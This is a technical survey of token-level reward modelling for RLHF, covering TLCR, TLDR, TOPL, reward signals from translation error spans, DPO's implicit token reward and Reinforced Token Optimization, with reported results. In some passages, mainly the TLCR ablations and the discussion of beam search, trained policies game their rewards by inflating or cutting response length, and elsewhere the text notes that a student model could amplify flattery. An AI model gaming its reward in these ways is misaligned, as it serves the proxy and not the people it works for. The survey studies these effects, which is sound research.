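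The trained policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. As measured by the factuality model, 81.6% of its sentences were free of such errors, against 78.1% for the preference-trained policy and 74.9% before reinforcement learning. Its answers were no more relevant than before reinforcement learning. When workers compared 200 pairs of answers for overall quality, they preferred the new method's answer 61 times and the other answer 49 times, with the rest tied, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were early results from a small model, but later work adopted the idea of separate, local rewards.

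A second experiment, on reducing toxic text from GPT-2, needed no new labels. Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on human-labelled comments from online platforms, scored the text after every sentence, and the reward was the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. This is potential-based shaping, so the rewards add up to a single score for the whole text, apart from a constant. The policy learned faster than with one score at the end, and the most toxic of every four outputs averaged 0.081 instead of 0.130 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Perspective was not trained on GPT-2's text, so in this case a trained scorer did generalise to text from a new source, though Perspective also measured the result.

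Wu and colleagues were more cautious about their own reward models and chose not to use them on ChatGPT's answers, because models trained on T5's output might not generalise to another system's. The factuality model's mistakes support that caution. It often erred when a sentence rephrased the passage instead of copying from it, and more capable language models rephrase more.

### Labels from a minimal revision

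Most preference data have no labels on individual words or passages within the responses. *TLCR* (Yoon et al., 2024) uses a stronger language model to create these labels. The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses, and rewrites the rejected one to match people's preferences with as few changes as possible.
2. A program finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the revised one. Tokens that disappear from the rejected response become negative, tokens that are new in the revised response become positive, and all the others are neutral.
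3. A second model, the discriminator, learns to predict the labels from the prompt and the text so far. Its target is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one.
4. During PPO, a token to which the discriminator gives probability D receives a reward of 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the rejected response is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987" and GPT-4 changes it to "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." If each word is one token, the smallest edit is one substitution and one insertion. "1987" is labelled negative, "November" and "1989" are labelled positive, and the other words are neutral in both versions. If the trained discriminator later gives "1987" a probability of 0.1 in this position, the policy's reward for that word is −0.8. A probability of 0.95 for "1989" gives a reward of +0.9, and 0.5 for "fell" gives a reward of 0.

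Comparing the chosen and rejected responses directly would be much less informative, because two independent answers to the same question usually differ in nearly every word, and most of those differences are unrelated to why one was preferred.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with Llama-2-7B as both discriminator and policy. The baselines included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model; ReMax, a simpler alternative to PPO; and FIGA, an earlier method with fixed token rewards.

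| Training method | MT-Bench score | TLCR's win rate against it on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.90 | 84.9% |
| DPO | 4.33 | 80.1% |
| FIGA | 4.35 | 77.3% |
| PPO, whole-response reward | 4.68 | 77.2% |
| ReMax, whole-response reward | 4.76 | 66.7% |
| TLCR with rewards fixed at +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 | 60.8% |
| TLCR | 5.04 | – |

GPT-4 wrote the revisions and judged both benchmarks, so a policy could score well partly by writing like GPT-4, which makes the human test important. Five annotators chose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts, and TLCR's received 45% of the votes (an even split would be 25%).

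As a control for the extra data, Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary whole-response reward model on pairs of rejected responses and GPT-4's revisions of them. PPO with that model scored 4.21 on MT-Bench, lower than with the original pairs. The revisions helped only when the training kept track of which words had changed.

Other ablations show that a policy can easily exploit rewards of only one sign. When trained without negative rewards, the policy wrote longer and longer responses to collect more positive tokens. It cut its responses short when there were no positive rewards, because each extra token could only lower its total reward. In both cases, the text also became less natural and very different from the starting model's.

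### What the revising model passes on

The discriminator's scores have a simple interpretation. Suppose that, among tokens that look alike in context, a share p₊ have positive labels and a share p₋ have negative ones. Training pushes D towards the average target:

D = p₊ + 0.5 × (1 − p₊ − p₋), so 2D − 1 = p₊ − p₋

The reward estimates how much more often GPT-4 adds such a token than removes it. Yoon and colleagues describe the continuous scores as degrees of preference, but the size of a score depends on how predictable the edit is, and a predictable edit can be trivial. A spelling that GPT-4 always corrects will score close to −1, while a dangerous claim that it corrects half the time and otherwise leaves alone will score −0.5. In one published example, the discriminator marks down "samoosa", the usual spelling in South Africa.

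An error that GPT-4 misses is labelled neutral in the training data. If a response contradicts itself, GPT-4 can change either statement, and whichever one it changes gets the label. On held-out text, the discriminator matched 81.4% of the labels, which Yoon and colleagues interpret as agreement with human preference. But the labels came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure mainly measures how well the discriminator imitates GPT-4.

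Another problem is that only GPT-4 is given the chosen response. GPT-4 may replace a wrong date because the chosen response contains the right one, and the discriminator then has to predict the correction from facts already stored in its weights. If the fact isn't there, the discriminator can learn only that certain kinds of word tend to be wrong. This should reduce accuracy most on subjects far from the training data. TLCR was trained and tested only on chat, so its results don't show how large the effect is.

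### Errors planted in good text

Scoring is easier when the input contains the evidence, as when a model describes a picture or summarises a document. It's also easy to make labels for such tasks by introducing errors into accurate text.

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained a token-level reward model for image descriptions. They used Llama-3.1-70B, without access to the images, to change details in accurate captions, such as turning one duck into four or moving an object from left to right. A second check discarded failed changes. Comparing the two versions of each caption gave a label for every token, and they trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to predict the labels. It labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but labelling every token good would have scored more than 95%. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks bad tokens ahead of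 good ones, was only 45.7 out of 100. It was slightly more accurate at judging whole responses than a response-level model trained on the same data (88.2% against 86.7%).

Fu and colleagues then ran the trained detector, without retraining, on ten other models' descriptions of 800 new images. When people checked 100 samples with captions from three of these models, they found that the detector had missed errors in roughly 9% to 10% of sentences. It flagged 25 of GPT-4V's captions. With the wrong words marked, GPT-4V revised 21 of them, improving 12 and worsening 2. When asked to correct itself without the marks, it revised 15 and improved only 2. Human annotators repairing faulty captions needed 33 seconds with the marks and 111 seconds with only a verdict on the whole caption. These results are better evidence of transfer than accuracy on planted errors, since real mistakes may look quite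 different. The tests cover only detection and correction, and Fu and colleagues left reinforcement learning with these rewards to later work.

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) trained reward models for image description on labelled sentences and parts of sentences. More recently, *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* introduced Perceval, a reward model that extracts claims about an image from a response, checks each against the image and supplies feedback during reinforcement learning. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for text that is meant to find hallucinations but could also provide token rewards.

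Fu and colleagues also noticed that training the detector improved the model underneath it. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) turned this side effect into a training method, TOPL, in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. Their data come from FAVA, which contains model-written summaries with deliberately inserted errors. They attach a small scoring layer partway up a language model and train it to tell faithful tokens from corrupted ones, while also training low-rank adapters (LoRA), a compact set of changes to the model's weights. They then discard the scoring layer, keep the weight changes, and generate text with the model's original output layer. The reward model itself thus becomes the policy without any reinforcement learning.

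The main test used unfamiliar documents. After training on FAVA, each model summarised up to 300 documents from each of 11 other datasets, and a separate fact-checking model scored every sentence against its document. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| The same, with one label per summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
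| Supervised training | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Lowering the probability of each bad token | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |

TOPL has the best average, and the drop with one label per summary suggests that the location of the errors is useful information. However, the gains are small, and on Llama a simpler token-level method did slightly better. Results on familiar data also don't predict results on new documents very well. On FAVA's own test set, TOPL's Gemma model scored 0.812, below supervised training at 0.837 and DPO at 0.848.

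Huang and colleagues also varied the labels. Changing the ratio of good to bad tokens made little difference, but training on good tokens alone gave clearly worse results. Random labels badly damaged the performance of Llama and Gemma. But Qwen still did better than its untrained version when trained on random labels, so the content of the labels can't explain all of its gain.

Learning to classify tokens with TOPL seems to teach a model both to detect unfaithful text and to move away from it when writing. LoRA's weight change is the product of two thin matrices. The first extracts a few features from the model's internal representation, and the second adds to the representation in proportion to those features. Huang and colleagues found that with the first matrix after TOPL, a random faithful token ranked above a random corrupted one about 75% of the time, compared with 63% after supervised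 training and 50% for guessing. Strengthening the second matrix's contribution made the summaries more factual, up to a point.

In this experiment, the trained model's ability to write faithful summaries carried over to new documents, although the task was still summarisation. The scoring layer had been removed by then, so the result doesn't show how accurate the token scores would have been on those documents.

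Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately for translation, using human annotations of word quality in four language pairs. On new sentences in the same language pairs, it scored 0.930 on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, against 0.919 for supervised training. The method therefore transferred from summarisation to translation, but they did not test the trained summarisation model on translation.

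### Translation and marked error spans

Translation is unusual in already having labelled errors, because professional translators highlight each wrong span and grade its severity when they evaluate systems. xCOMET was trained partly on such annotations and can predict error spans as well as an overall score.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used xCOMET as a ready-made token reward model. Every word in a span receives the same reward, based on the span's severity. If the policy splits a word into several tokens, each token receives that word's reward, so xCOMET and the policy don't need to tokenise text the same way.

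The reward values assigned to each error severity strongly affected the results. The standard evaluation scheme gives 0 to correct words and −1, −5 and −25 to minor, major and critical errors. When Ramos and colleagues trained an English–French system with those rewards, it scored 85.97 on COMET22, another quality metric, which was no better than the 86.01 from supervised training alone. With the same labels but their own scale of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the score rose to 87.17. On the new scale even a critical error gets a positive reward, so every extra word adds to the total. The scale may therefore not suit tasks where the length of a good answer is less constrained than in translation.

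One fixed version of xCOMET supplied the rewards for training three different policies. On English–German text from a 2024 competition, token rewards beat a single score computed from the same error spans for NLLB, a dedicated translation model (66.4 against 65.4 on COMET22), for the language model Tower (74.7 against 72.4) and for Gemma (71.1 against 70.4). The same trained token scorer therefore worked for several models, within the task it was built for. Human judges rated token and sentence rewards about equally on 200 shorter examples from 2018, but preferred token rewards by 2.3 points out of 100 on the 2024 texts, with larger gains on longer passages.

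A reward model that marks spans can be hard to build. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead train a translation model directly on the translators' annotations. Their main difficulty is that a marked span contains tokens that aren't mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly writes "disguise", split into the tokens "dis" and "guise". After "dis", "guise" is the sensible way to finish the word, so the model shouldn't learn to avoid it.

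They therefore penalise the span as a unit:

loss = −severity × log(1 − probability of the whole span)

If "dis" has probability 0.2 and "guise" then has probability 0.95, the span has probability 0.19. When the loss applies to the whole span, it pushes down the raw score of a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. That gives 0.8 for "dis" and 0.05 for "guise", so "guise" is pushed one-sixteenth as much. If the loss treated each token separately, as −log(1 − p), the push would be proportional to p, and "guise" would get most of it. A correctly placed label can still do harm if the training rule spreads it evenly over the tokens.

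Zhang and colleagues also give no credit for correct words that follow an error, because the improved model should rarely have to continue from that error. On English–German, their method lowered a measure of translation error from 4.20 to 2.94, compared with 3.57 for supervised training on the same translations and 3.79 for DPO. The DPO preference pairs were made by adding up the same annotations, so the method's advantage over DPO comes from using the annotations' locations. On Chinese–English, their method and DPO scored about the same on this measure, but DPO did much worse on a second one. The training translations dated from 2020 and 2021 and the test texts from 2023, and the English–German test used whole paragraphs, so the trained translation model handled a modest shift.

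### Faults without a location

Zhang and colleagues argue that many labels for whole responses already depend on finding a particular passage. Someone who calls a response false has usually found the false statement, so marking it takes little extra effort and keeps information that a single label for the whole response would lose. The argument is convincing for wrong facts, mistranslations and miscounted objects. It also explains why most of the successful examples are about faithfulness.

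Other faults are harder to assign to specific words. A condescending reply may contain no single condescending word. If a response omits a needed warning, none of its words can be labelled as the fault. TLCR can partly represent the omission, since GPT-4 may insert the warning, whose words are then labelled positive. But a policy that never generates the warning never receives the reward for it.

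In one ablation, Wu and colleagues removed the completeness model, leaving only local scores. The answers stayed concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information. When they removed the relevance model instead, the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers became about three quarters longer, and their completeness score rose sharply.

Local labels have the opposite weakness to preference pairs, because they constrain the parts of a response without guaranteeing that the parts add up to the verdict a person would give. Three harmless slips can outweigh one fatal mistake, or a long answer can score higher by accumulating small rewards. TLCR's totals worked reasonably well in chat. An ordinary reward model trained on whole responses gave the policy trained with TLCR an average score of 4.13, compared with 4.28 for the policy trained to maximise that score. The version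 of TLCR with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 got only 3.04, even though it used the same labels.

Wu and colleagues combine local labels for relevance and factuality with a whole-answer score for completeness. Someone still has to choose a weight for each. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and cut the share of sentences without factual errors from 86% to 76%, although the factuality model and its labels hadn't changed.

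## The token reward hidden in a preference-tuned model

Labeling individual words requires annotators or a stronger model. DPO provides a score for every token without such labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, points out that the trained policy is also a reward model. Anyone who has both the policy and the reference model can compute the scores.

### From the DPO loss to an implicit reward

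DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. For any reward R on complete responses, a known formula gives the policy that best meets this goal:

π\*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(R(response) / β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. The best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but tilts them towards high-reward responses, more steeply when β is small. Solving for the reward gives

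R(response) = β × log(π\*(response) / π_ref(response)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The quantity β × log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is the drift penalty from RLHF with the sign reversed.

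A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and the implicit reward splits into one term per token. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether the individual terms mean anything. Rafailov et al. and Zhong et al. independently worked out an answer to that question in 2024.

### What the score of one token measures

Let V(state) be the most that a policy can expect to earn from that point to the end, after paying the drift penalty. Let Q(state, token) be the same quantity if the policy adds a particular token first. The best policy is then a softmax of Q, weighted by the reference model:

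π\*(token) = π_ref(token) × exp((Q(state, token) − V(state)) / β)

Q and V are also linked by the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

Q(state, token) = r(state, token) + V(next state), with V = 0 at the end of the response

Taking the logarithm of the softmax and substituting the Bellman equation gives the central result:

β × log(π\*(token) / π_ref(token)) = Q(state, token) − V(state) = r(state, token) + V(next state) − V(state)

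(Rafailov and colleagues count the reference model's log-probability as part of Q. Keeping it outside gives the same result.)

A token's implicit reward is its original reward plus the change in value it causes. This sum is the token's advantage under the best policy. The change in value is a potential-based shaping term, so the intermediate values cancel when the implicit rewards are added along a response. The total is the sum of the original rewards, minus V(prompt). Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so V(prompt) cancels when they are compared, and the implicit rewards predict exactly the same preferences as the original token rewards.

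In the Canberra example, suppose the reference model follows "It is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, and then always writes a full stop. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that the whole reward is given at the full stop, 1.2 after "Canberra" and 0.2 after "Sydney". The value after "It is" then equals 0.5 × log(0.6 × e^2.4 + 0.4 × e^0.4) ≈ 0.99.

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Implicit reward |
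|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| full stop after Canberra | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.99 | 0.2 | −0.79 |
| full stop after Sydney | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The implicit reward falls on the city names, although the original reward came one token later. The other two scorings of this pair, which put the credit on the right city or on the wrong one, lead to the same four implicit rewards because the best policy is the same in all three cases (it writes "Canberra" 92% of the time). The formula therefore selects one of the many ways to place credit that fit the preference pairs equally well, and its selection is sensible because the credit falls where the policy chooses the city.

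### The gap between the best policy and the trained one

All of this is true of π\*, but a developer only has a model trained with DPO. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) explicitly substitutes the DPO model for π\*, on the grounds that DPO and token-level RLHF have the same optimum. Zhong and colleagues likewise call the DPO model a proxy for the unknown best policy. The quality of the proxy depends on whether training got close to the optimum and whether the data were rich enough to define the right optimum.

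Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the best policy for some token reward. They also prove that any token reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent in implicit form, so DPO can represent any such reward. But the first result also means that a badly trained model gives a complete and well-formed set of advantages for the wrong reward.

A single pair can't prevent the implicit reward from landing on the wrong token. Suppose DPO training leaves the probabilities of both city names unchanged and makes the full stop after "Sydney" 0.14 times as probable as before. The implicit reward is then 0 for "Sydney" and −1 for the full stop after it. The gap between the two responses is still 1, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy, but the trained model will write "It is Sydney" as often as before and then continue the sentence. This solution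 would have a high loss if people had also compared all those longer sentences with the right answer. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so which solution training finds also depends on how the network tends to generalise.

The derivation also requires that people judge responses as if adding up token rewards, that both responses start from the same prompt, and that each token determine the next state with certainty. The last condition fails when transitions are random. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a search engine and continues from the results. The value then changes for reasons unrelated to the token, and the intermediate terms no longer cancel.

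### What the early experiments measured

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary between 38k and 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The implicit reward singled out both changes and stayed about the same on the other words. It singled out the management position even though a 250k salary makes that error more plausible. It also singled out "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints, and "iPhone" in a summary of a post about choosing a video camera.

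Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are illustrations. The errors are blatant, and there is no count of how often the scores find an error or flag a correct word. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a contrary example, a response pair in which DPO's scores were nearly uniform. DPO gave lower scores to a few plainly wrong tokens, such as a "13", but missed subtler differences.

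*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how stable the scores are during DPO training. The tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, overlapped by only 56% between early and late training. Scores also fluctuated more at positions where the reference model was less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86). The scores a developer reads off therefore depend on when training stops.

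Token scores from late in training do seem to contain more information than early ones. Zhao and colleagues weighted each token in the DPO loss by the size of its score. When the weights kept changing during training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 50.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for ordinary DPO. When the weights were frozen after a short warm-up, it won only 41.2%. On MT-Bench, however, the version with changing weights did worse than DPO, scoring 6.9 against 8.2. Zhao and colleagues think that the high scores others have found on punctuation and line breaks reflect an early stage of training. But they measured whether scores settle and whether using them improves results, and scores can settle while still being high on the wrong tokens.

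Beam search offers a less direct test. It extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best policy, searching for probable text is equivalent to searching for high reward with the drift penalty included. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as judge, five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% compared with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-optimisation.

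This result fits the theory but is weak evidence about token credit. Beam search ranks text by the policy's probability, which combines the implicit reward with the reference model's probability. The experiment compared DPO models at three values of β but did not run the same search on the reference model, so some of the gain could come from search alone.

The theory explains more convincingly why DPO training often makes the chosen responses less probable. The implicit reward, averaged over tokens that the reference model would write, equals −β times the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probabilities differ. This average is zero before training and negative afterwards. In the Canberra example it is 0.6 × 0.21 − 0.4 × 0.79 ≈ −0.19. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble its own text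 and their implicit rewards fall too, while the gap between them and the rejected responses widens. Rafailov and colleagues saw no clear trend in a run without that fine-tuning.

A token's score is therefore informative only in comparison with the scores of other tokens that could have gone in the same place, and a negative score does not necessarily mean the token is a mistake. Totals are also hard to interpret, because each additional token of ordinary, reference-like text lowers the total on average.

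### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues put the implicit reward to work in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They train one copy of the model with DPO and freeze it. A fresh copy of the starting model then learns with PPO, writing its own responses, and the frozen model helps to score every token:

reward at token t = β₁ × log(π_DPO / π_ref) − β₂ × log(π / π_ref) + (at the last token only) β₃ × R(response)

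The first term is the implicit reward, the second is the usual drift penalty, and R is the score of an ordinary response-level reward model. Zhong and colleagues include R because it helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. In the main experiment, β₁ was 0.05, β₂ was 0.01 and β₃ was 1.

This approach is attractive because it needs only an existing set of preference pairs, with no labels on words and no stronger model to rewrite responses. The scores depend only on the text so far, so unlike attention weights, they don't shift when later words arrive. The extra computation is modest, since the response-level reward model can be small. Zhong and colleagues used one with a billion parameters alongside an 8-billion-parameter policy.

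They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard (corrected for style). SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
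| PPO, whole-response reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total corrected to equal R | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO clearly beats PPO and DPO, and the last three rows help explain why. Moving the rewards to the end of each sentence or response leaves the total unchanged, so in theory the best policy stays the same, but the results got worse the longer the rewards were delayed.

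The last row tests the reverse. Zhong and colleagues subtracted the DPO model's total from the reward at the final token, so that each response's total reward equalled its score from the response-level reward model, and the DPO model affected only when the reward arrived. This did about as well as full RTO, so most of the benefit comes from the placement of the credit and very little from the DPO model's total score for the response. That makes sense if the token scores are close to true advantages. PPO then gets useful feedback on each token immediately, whereas with a single reward at the end it has to learn to predict what each token will lead to.

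These experiments are stronger evidence for token credit than the coloured examples, but they are still indirect because they measure the policy, not the scores. The comparison with PPO is also imperfect because the PPO baseline used a different reward model with 8 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred RTO's output to DPO's in 61% of 100 comparisons and to PPO's in 67%. PPO was a weak baseline on this task, winning only 41% against the supervised model.

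Zhong and colleagues also claim that RTO needs less data. Their search argument assumes scores from an ideal model, but a second theorem covers learning from preference pairs. It bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth, as long as the pairs cover the kind of text the best policy writes. The theorem applies to a version of RTO that penalises unfamiliar text, and it assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. The practical version drops this penalty and takes its scores from DPO, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it. The experiments do agree with the claim, as RTO matched PPO's result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early.

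### A scorer with the same start and the same data

In RTO, the DPO model and the policy start as the same model, and the DPO model learned from preference pairs that the policy could have learned from directly. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) ask what the policy can gain from such a scorer, and whether it can become better than the model that scores it.

The reward formula gives part of the answer. Drop the response-level term and set β₁ equal to β₂. The reward for each token is then β × log(π_DPO / π), and the policy with the highest average reward is the DPO model itself, so perfect training would only reproduce it. In general the best policy is

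π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × (π_DPO(response) / π_ref(response))^λ, where λ = β₁ / β₂

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes the same trade-off in distillation, the training of a student model to imitate a teacher. With λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and with λ above 1 it continues past the teacher in the direction the teacher moved. In the Canberra example, λ = 1.25 would raise the probability of "Canberra" from 92% to 95%. λ = 5, the value in Zhong and colleagues' main experiment, would raise it above 99.99% if PPO got that far and no other reward interfered. If the DPO model had learned to prefer "Sydney", λ = 5 would strengthen that preference too.

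Raising λ slightly above 1 can help. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning into a student of the same size. The student recovered the teacher's abilities at λ = 1 and surpassed the teacher in all settings, on both mathematics and code, at λ = 1.25. At λ = 1.5 training could become unstable, partly because some tokens have very large log-ratios for reasons unrelated to quality.

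Chen and colleagues trained the teacher and the student on the same fixed set of 16 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, with every response marked right or wrong. The teacher trained for many steps with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the most successful version, a cross-entropy loss fitted the teacher's implicit reward to the right-or-wrong labels, much as DPO fits it to preference pairs. The student also began from the starting model but trained for 32 steps or fewer. Each token's advantage was log(π_teacher / π_start), rescaled, and a PPO-style limit kept the updates small.

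The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems for two small reasoning models. SAPO is a version of GRPO with a softer limit on updates.

| Teacher's training | Qwen3-4B teacher | Qwen3-4B student | Nanbeige4-3B teacher | Nanbeige4-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.5 | – | 72.5 | – |
| GRPO | 69.0 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| SAPO | 69.9 | 70.6 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
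| Cross-entropy | 72.9 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Squared error | 36.4 | 71.1 | 37.1 | 74.9 |

With the first three kinds of teacher, the student was about as good or slightly better. It beat the teacher by a wide margin mainly when the teacher had trained too cautiously. On one set of problems, a Qwen3-4B teacher with a strong drift penalty scored 61.0 and its student 65.1. Weakening the penalty brought the teacher to 67.6, and its student no longer surpassed it. Chen and colleagues also tried log(π_teacher / π_student) as the signal, which fades as the student catches up, and the student stopped at the teacher's level (61.2). So a student's lead over its teacher may only mean that someone could have trained the teacher better. (Chen and colleagues also used this set of problems to choose their settings, so the exact scores are probably a little flattering.)

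The more dependable gain is that the student drifts less from the starting model. After one batch of data, a cautious version of the student had a KL divergence from that model of 0.010, against 0.041 for the teacher, and kept just over half of the teacher's improvement. This left more room for further training. A new teacher that started from this student and trained on a second batch averaged 75.6 on three of the problem sets, while the first teacher reached no more than 74.0 when it continued on a second batch. Evidently, many of the changes a model undergoes in aggressive training don't improve its accuracy, and distillation can leave some of them out.

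Squared-error training made the teachers much worse at solving problems, yet their token scores still improved the students. The scores came from comparing the final teacher with an earlier, even more damaged checkpoint of itself, since comparing it with the starting model didn't work. A model can therefore give useful token rewards without being able to write good answers, provided that it is compared with the right reference model. Chen and colleagues have no theory of when this works. The method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on a programming benchmark from 56.1 to 63.7 with one learning rate for the damaged checkpoint, but lowered it to 40.2 with another.

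This method suits right-or-wrong answers better than it would suit human preferences. If a maths teacher's direction of change leads to more correct answers, it is reasonable to expect that going further in that direction will help. Preference data may also reward length or flattery, and a student that goes further than its teacher could pick up more of both. Chen and colleagues' students also learned from stored responses that their teachers had already trained on, whereas RTO scores text that the policy has just written and the DPO model has never seen. The original DPO paper left open how well DPO policies generalise beyond their training data compared with an explicit reward model, and in RTO that question applies to every token the frozen model scores.

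## Testing the implicit reward on new wording and new subjects

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found the first systematic sign that implicit rewards become less accurate on unfamiliar text. They trained two reward models on the same pairs, starting from the same language model. One was the implicit reward of a DPO model, and the other was an explicit reward model, the usual kind in RLHF, which has its own output layer for the score. They then froze both and counted how often each ranked the chosen response above the rejected one on new pairs. This experiment tests the trained reward models themselves, while most of those described so far test a training method.

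### Two reward models from the same pairs

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each training run used one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4; HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness; or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The tests used held-out pairs from the training dataset and pairs from five other datasets, including summaries and answers researched on the web.

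On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models performed about equally well, with the explicit one doing better in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit one did better in more than 90%. Across all the shifted tests, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. It could fall behind on other datasets even when it did better on held-out pairs. After training on HH-RLHF, Gemma-7B's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

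The datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, and asked GPT-4 to label them. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The test with new responses is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning.

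Even a gap of 3 points can matter in training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B write eight responses to each new prompt. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO. After two rounds with the explicit reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. With the implicit reward, it rose to 11.1%.

Later benchmarks support the same conclusion, but less clearly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4, against 70.0 for a strong explicit reward model of the same size. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap may have little to do with how they compute the score. The version of DPO also matters. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tests several versions on UltraFeedback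 and two unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy fell most for DPO+SFT and DPOP, which both add a term to keep the chosen responses probable.

### How one training step changes other scores

The two reward models share their data, their loss and almost all of their network, and differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked out why this small difference matters by calculating how one training step on one preference pair changes the score of another response. They simplified the calculation by assuming that training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal representations fixed.

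For an explicit reward model, the result is

change in score = step size × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

Here h is the network's representation of a prompt and a response, which is a list of numbers, and the dot is an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. Suppose the chosen response in a training pair is "It is Canberra" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney". The score of "The capital is Canberra" will also rise if the network represents it more like the chosen response than the rejected one. The words affect the change only through these representations, which tend to reflect meaning.

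For an implicit reward, every token of the new response is paired with every token of the training response:

change in score = step size × (sum of ρ × similarity over pairs with the chosen response − the same sum for the rejected response)

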